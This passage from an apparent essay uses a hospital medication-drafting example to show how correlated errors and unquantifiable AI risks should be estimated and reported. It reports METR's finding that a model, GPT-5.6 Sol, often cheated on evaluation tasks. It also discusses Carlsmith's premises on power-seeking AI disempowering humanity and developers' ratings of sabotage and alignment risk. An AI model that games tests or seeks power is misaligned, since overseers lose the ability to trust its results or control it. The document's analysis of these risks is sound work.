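The results for single pairs can be much worse. Version 8 failed 323 times and version 20, from the other university, failed 936 times. Multiplying their failure rates gives one joint failure in about 3.3 million tests, but version 20 failed every time version 8 did, which was about once in 3,100 tests.

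Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the check for whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Perhaps some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

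Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs and doesn't make the technique useless. Some of the technique's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The question is relevant again because language models have made programs easier to write. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program written to the same specification.

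### Language models that make the same mistake

Language models from different companies also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

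Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. A hospital that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than one that buys two mediocre ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

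They also had one model mark another's answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This matters to the hospital if it uses a language model to mark the thousands of test drafts that its pharmacists have no time to read.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting a stronger one.

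*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

None of these figures can go straight into the hospital's calculation. A multiple-choice question has few wrong answers, while a dose can be wrong in many ways. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. And the agreement rates start from questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often one model fails when the other does. The hospital would need that number if it compared drafts from two models and flagged any difference:

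P(undetected error) = P(first is wrong) × P(second is wrong, given that the first is) × P(same wrong dose, given both)

In an invented example, the first model gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 500 drafts, the second is also wrong in 1 of 5 of those cases, and the two wrong doses match in 3 of 5 of the cases where both are wrong. Multiplying these rates gives about one undetected error in 4,200 drafts. If each model were wrong once in 500 drafts and they failed independently, both would be wrong only once in 250,000 drafts, whether or not their doses matched. The hospital can measure how often the second model repeats the first one's failures without inspecting either model's internals, by giving the second model the records that misled the first.

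### Beta factors and Bayesian networks

Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, written β. It is the share of a part's failures that would also affect an identical part beside it. If each part fails with probability *q*, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)²

Suppose *q* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%. If the copies failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be one in a million, but the formula gives about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the first term. Adding a third copy would hardly help, because a cause that affects all the copies would still occur just as often.

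The formula is simple, but it needs a value for β, ideally estimated from records of similar parts failing together. The hospital is unlikely to find such records for language models that draft medication lists. The method also suits identical parts better than a checker and a pharmacist, who usually fail for different reasons.

A Bayesian network can represent those reasons separately. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the hospital's network, "database fault" would have arrows to the draft, the checker and the pharmacist. The calculation with a mixture of causes is a small Bayesian network worked out by hand.

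Analysts can also use a network to reason from effects back to causes. In the mixture, a wrong draft has a 10% chance of coming from the database. If the checker passes it, the chance rises to 53%, because database faults get past the checker more often than ordinary mistakes do. If the pharmacist approves it too, the chance is 77%. Most of the overdoses therefore come from database faults, even though these are less common than ordinary mistakes, and a hospital that reduced only ordinary mistakes would leave most of the overdoses in place.

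Jackson and colleagues like these networks because they make the causal structure explicit and let analysts update estimates as evidence arrives. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one thing does not directly affect another, which a reviewer can challenge. The same assumption is easy to overlook in a plain list of probabilities to multiply.

The drawback of the network is the number of probabilities it needs. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Even a simpler model that records only the correlation between each pair of parameters soon gets large. With *n* parameters there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 correlations and ten have 45.

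Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume that the steps are independent, and that this is rarely justified. In a cyberattack, for example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. An analyst who treats these steps as independent will underestimate how often an attacker succeeds at both. But they warn that modelling the dependence can introduce new numbers that are too uncertain to improve the estimate.

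Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops either, so the hospital would need an extended version to show how fewer corrections lead to a heavier workload for the pharmacist. A network also contains only the arrows that somebody draws. If nobody at the hospital knows that one unit field supplies both the dose and the maximum, the network will still produce a probability, with no sign that this connection is missing.

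### Six stages for Donald Trump

Dependence between steps causes a similar problem when every probability is a guess. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, he listed six stages Trump would have to get through, including the early contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the accumulation of delegates and an "endgame" at the convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination.

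The wiki Arbital uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, guesses a probability for each, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. The error comes from the probabilities people choose, since the multiplication rule is correct.

One reason they come out too low is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by a later stage. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. His early wins had shown that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. To estimate the fifth stage correctly in advance, Silver would have had to imagine what Trump would look like as a candidate after passing the first four. The hospital has the same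 problem with the pharmacist's error rate, which has to be the rate for drafts whose errors the checker has already missed.

People also treat stages as required when an event can happen without them. For example, Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so he didn't have to survive an endgame fight. People also tend to choose moderate probabilities for each stage, such as 50% or 70%, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely, and a sceptic has an incentive to do so.

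Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) point out in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* that every candidate had to survive stages like these, so the same reasoning would give each of the 17 candidates about a 2% chance of winning. Those chances add up to only 34%, but they should total nearly 100% because one of the candidates was almost certain to win.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things happen, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out. But Silver came to think it was too low, and *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver said the figures were subjective odds and not the output of a statistical model, partly because the nomination process dated only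 from 1972 and had produced little data. Somewhat higher odds at each stage would have put the estimate in his later range, since six stages at 70% each multiply to 12%.

A hospital can make the same mistake with safeguards. If it listed ten and guessed that each would miss half of all errors, it would conclude that fewer than one error in 1,000 gets through. Adding an eleventh safeguard to the list would halve that figure, even if it caught no errors that the others missed.

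### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known argument of this kind about AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for those plans, and outperform people at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises about what will happen by 2070.

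1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in total.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
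6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise after the first is conditional on those before it, as the exact rule requires. Carlsmith's estimate for all six together was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to produce such an increase, since raising six probabilities from 61% to 68% raises their product from about 5% to about 10%.

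Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. Carlsmith had also given a three-premise version of the argument, which still came to about 5%. Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought 77% was still a bit low, because he had not fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy and because catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident.

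The number of stages can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, since both figures come from the same three premises. Soares expected such systems sooner and thought they would be much harder to make safe. He may still be right that long lists lower estimates, but Carlsmith's estimate did not rise when he halved the number of premises. That is weak evidence, because Carlsmith already knew his estimate from the longer version when he wrote the shorter one.

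Carlsmith replied that he didn't think his premises missed most of the probability. He said that some arguments require several things to be true, and that three is close to the minimum here. He also suggested factors that could affect several premises at once, such as a general lack of competence in how society responds. That would be a common cause, like the hospital's database fault. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that it is easy to miss how many things have to be true for a claim to hold if nobody breaks it into parts.

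Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, calls the method "a doomed methodology" and would abandon it. That seems too strong, because a single guess about the whole outcome contains the same uncertainties in a form that nobody can examine. Soares more usefully suggests breaking down the opposite outcome as well. An analyst might divide an overdose within a year into six stages and give each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. The analyst might then list five things that must all go right for the year to pass without an overdose and give each a 90% chance, which multiplies to about 59%. Exactly one of the two outcomes will happen, so the results should add up to 100%. They add up to only 61%, so some of the guesses must be wrong.

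*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone could make an event look likely by listing many alternative routes to it and overestimating the probability of each. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. At 3% each, the chance is 26%.

### When to split a step

Splitting a step helps when there is better data on the parts than on the whole, as with the harmless and harmful failures of NASA's two amplifiers. It also helps when the parts behave differently. For example, splitting wrong drafts into database faults and ordinary mistakes changed the hospital's result by a factor of four.

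Otherwise, splitting the chain into steps mainly adds guesses. Suppose each guess is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and a product of *k* guesses is typically off by a factor of about 2^√*k*, which is 4 for four steps and 8 for nine. If all the errors go the same way, as they tend to in the multiple-stage fallacy, nine steps are off by a factor of 512, an error that only a very bad direct guess at the whole chain would exceed.

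Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that more complicated models were worthwhile with the data now available. Finer detail can make results seem more accurate than they are, and the results may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. The experts suggested that simpler models might give more stable answers, and that combining several weak sources of evidence could at least produce an estimate of the right order of magnitude.

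The hospital could avoid multiplication by testing the whole chain at once, but it would need far more tests. To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 results without a failure, by the rule of three, and a pharmacist would have to review every draft that the checker passed. Testing the three steps separately takes only a few thousand drafts, which is a large part of the reason to break a chain into steps.

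A better compromise is to test each step on the cases that got through the step before. The hospital could alter records in a test copy of the database until it had 400 wrong drafts, and run these through the checker. If 200 passed, it would mix them into the pharmacists' ordinary work in a training exercise. If the pharmacists approved 60, then 15% of the original 400 would have reached a patient. Multiplying 15% by the 1 in 500 drafts that are wrong gives 3 in 10,000, the same result as the calculation with the shared database fault.

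This method accounts for the dependence between the checker and the pharmacist without a beta factor, a table of correlations, or access to the model's internals. But the 15% applies only to faults like those in the 400 drafts, and the hospital can test only the kinds of database change it has thought of.

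## How to report a risk that cannot be quantified

The hospital's analysts now have a few measured rates, some upper limits, and several unquantified risks, meaning risks they have identified but for which nobody can give a defensible probability. A manager may read a blank in the report as zero, or mistake a guess for a measurement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that being unable to measure a risk does not mean it is high or low.

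### Four reasons for a missing number

In the usual calculation, an analyst lists every possible accident, estimates how often each one happens (f) and how much harm it does (c), and adds up the products:

Total risk = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* describes probabilistic risk analysis as useful when people know which outcomes worry them and mainly need to estimate the probabilities, but impractical for systems built on language models, especially against adversaries who adapt. A frequency can be missing from the risk calculation for quite different reasons, and readers need to know which one applies.

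There may be too little data to quantify a risk. The supplier has sent 36 updates without changing a unit, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance of a change is about 8% per update. The analysts can report that limit, but they can't call the change "rare", because an 8% chance per update would mean a 63% chance of at least one change in a year of monthly updates.

Analysts may also disagree about the risk model, which describes how the parts of the system affect one another. When the hospital treated its safeguards as independent, it calculated one overdose every five years. When it allowed for a shared database fault, it calculated six a year. Neither side believes the average, which is about three a year. A report should give both figures and state the assumption that separates them. It should also say what would help settle the dispute, in this case the supplier's schema.

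Some frequencies depend on what people decide to do. A pharmacist who checks 40 lists a day misses one error, and at 60 lists the same pharmacist misses three, so the error rate depends partly on the workload the manager sets. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to whether a hacker will alter the database, because attackers change their methods when defences change. In both cases, stating the risk with an "if" is more honest than giving a single rate.

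Finally, for failures nobody has listed, analysts can only describe how they searched and what they left out. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for such risks. They also single out "unknown knowns", which analysts miss because of blind spots in their method and which often surface only once the system is in use. The hospital could look for these with little effort by showing its list of failures to ward staff who did not help write it.

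| Why there is no number | Misleading wording | More useful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | "Unit changes are rare" | "No change in 36 updates, so at most about 8% per update" |
| Disputed risk model | "About three overdoses a year" | "One in five years if the safeguards fail independently; six a year if they share a database fault" |
| Depends on someone's choices | "Pharmacists miss one error a day" | "One a day at 40 lists per pharmacist, three at 60; the manager sets the number" |
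| Failure not listed | "No other significant risks" | "Two teams searched for three days without the schema; they did not cover the children's wards" |

### Deciding from the consequence

Under ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of harm must list the possible consequences instead. The manufacturer then uses the list to decide whether the risk is acceptable and how to control it. Under the same rule, the hospital would record that the changed unit could cause a patient who takes a drug four times a day to receive four times the right amount.

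As amended in 2015, IEC 62304, the medical software standard that also covers software of unknown origin, requires manufacturers to classify software by the harm it could contribute to. They must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1, and they may count only safeguards outside the software. Software that could still contribute to death or serious injury falls into class C, which requires the most development work and records.

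This assumption is a worst case, not a forecast. If all 20,000 of the hospital's drafts a year were dangerously wrong, the checker missed 1 in 20, and the pharmacist approved 1 in 10 of those, 100 patients a year would receive an overdose. The real number is surely lower, but the calculation shows how much protection the hospital has without relying on the model, and it makes the checker and the pharmacist's review the obvious places to spend money.

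The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), gives up on probabilities for software for a similar reason, since past data rarely show how often a software function will fail. Analysts instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has. The result determines how thoroughly they must examine it. For software that could contribute to a death, the standard works roughly like this:

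| Software's degree of control | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with no time for anyone to intervene | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth | High |
| Acts, but people or other systems have time to intervene | The same | High |
| Acts or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth | Serious |
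| Supplies information for a person's decision | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth | Medium |

The last column matters most for closed components. The hospital might put its assistant in the third row, counting the dose checker and the pharmacist as independent safeguards. A stricter analyst would point out that the checker reads the same database as the model, and move the assistant up a row. The hospital would then have to analyse the model's code, which it can't usefully do. So under the standard, it would record the risk as "high", and somebody with enough authority would have to accept it. Missing access therefore raises the recorded risk, whereas in an ordinary FMEA table it only leaves a column empty.

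### Choosing the words

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) asks experts to quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can. They should describe the remaining uncertainties in words and state that their conclusion depends on assumptions about them. These descriptions should avoid terms that imply a probability, such as "unlikely", because a reader would reasonably conclude that somebody had estimated one.

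The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its likelihood terms stand for probabilities. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", describe how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. The IPCC generally uses the likelihood terms only for findings in which it has high confidence.

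This separation would prevent a common mistake at the hospital, where an analyst with little evidence about the supplier might write that the risk of a unit change is "low" when only the confidence is low. The 36 updates don't justify the word "unlikely" either, because they are compatible with a 63% chance of a change within a year.

NIST's voluntary framework asks organisations to start by measuring their most significant AI risks and to document those they will not or cannot measure. A report should say which of the two applies to each unmeasured risk. The hospital could measure how the assistant handles very long records, but its pharmacists haven't had time to mark the drafts. Nobody can yet measure what a model would do if it never suspected a test. More money would solve the first problem but probably not the second.

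Companies that develop the most capable models and choose to sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and must allow a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or somewhere in between, so "moderate" is an acceptable answer. How much a reader learns therefore depends largely on how the company defines such words.

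### The nuclear regulators' paper

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) stated in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Taken literally, this goes too far, since the hospital measured a 15% failure rate on altered records by running them through the system. The claim is easier to defend for the very low failure rates that nuclear safety requires, and for inputs unlike those in the tests.

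The regulators suggest asking whether the consequences of a failure would be tolerable and, if not, whether an independent, sufficiently reliable system would deal with them. They give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle hazardous material. If an AI system took over the handling, the risk of damage to the container might be negligible compared with the benefit of lower radiation doses for the workers. For some other uses, they say, the consequences may be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

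The regulators also sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. They would put the hospital's assistant in the group where a failure matters a great deal but a person can check the output before anyone acts on it. The main danger for this group is an error that nobody notices, so the regulators ask for robust verification. They add that they make no claim in their chart about how to quantify the risk.

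The paper explicitly sets out principles rather than requirements or guidance. According to a December 2024 briefing published by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024), the three regulators were considering another joint paper. The NRC web page on the subject, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, still presents the 2024 paper and lists no direct successor. The NRC is writing a new paper with French and German organisations, but that paper is about regulators' own use of language software, for example to classify incident reports.

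*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's ONR, summarises research that ONR commissioned. The research still found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, though ONR sees signs that a well-designed surrounding system may be enough in some applications. The report is not a formal regulatory position, but it advises operators who are very unsure of an AI component's reliability to start with stricter controls and relax them only when experience shows they are unnecessary.

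In one of ONR's two test cases, an AI system sorts X-ray images of welds into "cleared" and "unacceptable defect". A radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect, but checks the cleared ones only periodically. A false alarm therefore wastes some time, while a missed defect will probably stay missed. Overall accuracy, even at 99%, is a poor measure of this danger because most welds are sound. The operator would need to report how many of the defective welds the system clears.

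Participants in an international project that includes the same three regulators reached a similar view. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* reports that they considered explanations of an AI system's output insufficient by themselves where safety is at stake, and recommended guidance on managing the remaining risk with several layers of defence. The project runs until September 2027, according to NEA's *International Regulatory Sandbox* (2025), so more detailed advice may follow.

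Some AI systems produce a number that looks like the missing probability. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, warns that a model's "confidence value" is at best an approximation, and that analysts should not interpret it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. If the assistant displays "98% confident" beside a dose, the hospital can't report a 2% error rate on that basis. It could estimate the error rate by collecting 1,000 drafts with that label and counting the wrong ones, but the evidence would then be the count rather than the displayed confidence.

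### Order-of-magnitude bands

Between a precise probability and no number at all, analysts can use a band. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude for likelihood and severity, when data are too scarce for a precise figure. The assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The hospital might use these bands:

| Band | Overdoses |
|---|---|
| A | More than 10 a year |
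| B | 1 to 10 a year |
| C | One a year to one in 10 years |
| D | One in 10 years to one in 100 years |
| E | Less than one in 100 years |

The disputed estimates are one in five years, which falls in band C, and six a year, which falls in band B. The analysts can report "B or C, depending on whether the safeguards share a database fault". This is vague, but a manager can act on it because, if one of the two models is right, it rules out both "hardly ever" and "every week".

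A clean run of tests rules out only the highest bands. After 20,000 ordinary records without a dangerous draft, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about three dangerous drafts a year. If the hospital used the same bands for dangerous drafts, this result would rule out A and leave B to E open. An analyst who chose E because the tests produced no dangerous drafts would be claiming far more than the tests support.

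Bands also widen when analysts multiply them. Suppose each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, given the steps before it. The product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000, a thousandfold range. It is usually better to choose one band for the whole chain, or at least for the longest part of it that the hospital can test in one go.

Ten separate failure chains in band C together cause between one and ten overdoses a year, which is band B, so a table that lists only the individual chains can make the total risk look smaller than it is. A report that uses bands therefore also needs a band for the total. A smaller problem is that nearly equal estimates, such as 0.9 and 1.1 overdoses a year, can fall in different bands. Analysts can report both bands when an estimate is close to a boundary.

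### Fixed limits beside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed tests that a system must pass, no matter how unlikely the tested event is.

| Industry | Fixed test or rule | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor core survives a major coolant leak even if the worst single safety-system failure happens too | Frequency of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
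| Aviation | An aircraft can still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Hazards rated by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | A severity score for each known weakness, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Expected financial loss |
| Finance | Stress tests against a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession | The loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a few days |
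| Submarines | Evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective, for new technology such as lithium-ion batteries |

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies most heavily on fixed requirements. It certifies a submarine on "objective quality evidence", which means statements of fact that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or testing. Nobody can verify a probabilistic risk assessment this way, so the programme doesn't use one for certification. The hospital could apply the same test to the evidence in its report, accepting "Sixty of 400 wrong drafts got past both safeguards" but not "the vendor has a strong safety culture".

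A probability can leave out how bad the worst cases are, as an example from finance shows. If a bank's "95% value at risk" is $1 million a day, the bank expects to lose no more than that on 95% of days. On the other 5%, it could lose $2 million or $200 million, and the figure would be the same. Banks therefore also calculate the average loss on the days that exceed the limit. A hospital that reports how often overdoses happen should likewise report how large they could be.

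Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for AI, but they acknowledge that AI's opacity makes strong guarantees difficult. They call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

The hospital doesn't have to wait for that research. Its limit on the daily total comes from a separate reference, so the limit can serve as a fixed test outside the model. The analysts then need estimates only for errors that fall within the limit.

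### What AI developers wrote in 2026

AI companies have to describe risks that are far larger than a hospital's and have no accident record. In its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It defined this as the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. Without this definition, a reader might take "very low" to cover misuse as well.

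Anthropic kept the rating "very low" even as the risk it assessed rose. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated alignment risk, meaning the risk of harm from what the model itself does, as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rests partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed as very low risk. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the company's fuller wording, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic changed the wording to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

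A reader can't tell from the adjectives how much the risk rose at any of these points. It may have increased more while the wording stayed at "very low" than when it changed to "low". EFSA would advise attaching a range to such terms or dropping them. Anthropic could fairly reply that it has no catastrophes to count and that a numerical range would be mostly guesswork. Its comparisons with earlier models are more informative than the adjectives because they show the direction of change. They would be more useful if each card also listed the findings that would change a model's rating from one term to the next.

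On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model at that level. "Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and it is true whether the chance is 2% or 90%. It can still be a good basis for action. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, without waiting for a probability estimate. A fuller statement would also have described what evidence could rule the level out and how soon the company expected to have it.

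METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, so its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
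| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the upper end of the interval in that row is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

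METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement, which is good practice for a disputed model. If it had published only the first row, readers might have assumed that the interval of 5 to 40 hours included all the important uncertainty. That interval reflects uncertainty under only one scoring rule, and the result under another is far outside it. The hospital would mislead readers in the same way if it gave a narrow range for overdoses on the assumption that its safeguards fail independently and left out the other calculation.

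### Vague words, false arithmetic and blanket bans

One objection to reporting risk in words is that people interpret them very differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union or its allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

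Printing a numerical range beside a likelihood term helps readers interpret it. In experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took likelihood terms to mean much less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended, and that including numbers in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning. When analysts have no range to print, the best choice is to avoid likelihood terms and write "the hospital does not know how often this will happen". A manager may find that unsatisfying but probably won't misread it.

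Scores look more precise than they are. Suppose each step up a five-point occurrence scale means a failure happens ten times as often, and each step up a five-point severity scale means it does ten times as much harm. A failure with occurrence 1 and severity 5 then has the same expected harm as one with occurrence 3 and severity 3. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the rare disaster and 9 for the ordinary failure, so the disaster looks less important. Adding them correctly gives 6 for both, because the scores act as exponents of ten, and adding exponents is the same as multiplying the quantities.

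Bands can support simple arithmetic if every step on the scale has a stated size, but most FMEA scales don't state one. Even where they do, somebody has to decide whether a death counts as ten times a serious injury or a hundred times, and data about the model can't settle that. A report should show the occurrence and severity scores separately, so that a reader who disagrees with the weighting can still use them.

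An objection to rules based only on severity is that they could forbid almost everything. Many drugs can kill at the wrong dose, so any system that handles doses could contribute to a death. If the hospital rejected the assistant for that reason, it would also have to reject handwritten lists, which pharmacists and doctors get wrong too.

The existing standards mostly avoid this trap. ISO 14971 requires a list of consequences as a basis for controlling the risk, and IEC 62304 still lets manufacturers sell class C software if they do the extra work. MIL-STD-882E takes account of how much control the software has. ONR also expects operators to compare an AI system with the alternatives over its lifetime, although it admits that real-world data for this are often limited. If handwritten lists at the hospital lead to eight overdoses a year, the useful question is whether the assistant, with its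 safeguards, would lead to fewer.

The objection is partly right. If the worst outcome is catastrophic and no independent safeguard could contain it, a severity rule will forbid the use, however small the probability. The nuclear regulators accept this for some uses of AI. Society may lose some benefits as a result, but anyone who wants an exception has to supply the missing evidence, which seems right when the possible outcome is a catastrophe.

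### An entry for the hospital's report

An old-style entry for the changed unit might read "Database error: severity 9, occurrence 2, detection 9, total 162". The table below is a fuller version, written after the hospital installed the separate daily limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the supplier changes a unit without warning, patients could receive too much of a drug. The hospital does not know how often this will happen. The assistant cannot show a pharmacist a daily total above the maximum in the separate reference. |
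| Not inspected | The database schema; the model's weights, training data and filters; the publisher's process for updating the separate reference. |
| Evidence | No unit change in 36 monthly updates, so at most about 8% per update. Before the hospital installed the limit, 60 of 400 wrong drafts passed both the checker and the pharmacists in an exercise. The program has since rejected a dose just above the limit for each of 1,500 drugs. |
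| Assumptions | The separate reference does not take its data from the supplier. The vendor has not replaced the model since the tests. Real faults resemble those in the exercise. Pharmacists check about 40 lists a day. |
| Worst credible consequence | An overdose below the general maximum kills a patient with failing kidneys. One unit change could affect many patients before anybody noticed. |
| Safeguard | The program adds up all the lines for each drug and rejects totals above the limit. Pharmacists see the daily total, the source of the limit and the patient's kidney results. |
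| What would change the judgement | A new model version; any change to database fields; a pharmacist's correction that involves a unit; more than 50 lists a day per pharmacist; access to the schema. |
| Who accepts the risk | The medical director, until 31 March or the next model update, whichever comes first. |

The entry states what is guaranteed separately from what is unknown. The guarantee depends on code that the hospital can read and a reference that it can check. It does not cover every overdose. If a patient with failing kidneys needs 100 mg a day and the altered unit turns this into 300 mg, the draft stays under the 400 mg limit, so the pharmacist has to catch the mistake.

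The entry also gives no band for the number of overdoses, because the number of patients harmed by each unit change depends on how common the drug is and how quickly somebody notices. The hospital can reduce the number harmed by checking a sample of doses after every update. Once it has records of how long detection takes, it may be able to choose a band.

The entry names the medical director because the vendor and the supplier can't accept the risk on the hospital's behalf. ONR tells nuclear operators that they may pass some governance work to their suppliers but remain legally accountable themselves. The person who signs also needs the authority to switch the assistant off. The entry has an expiry date so that they have to review it even if nobody has reported a problem.
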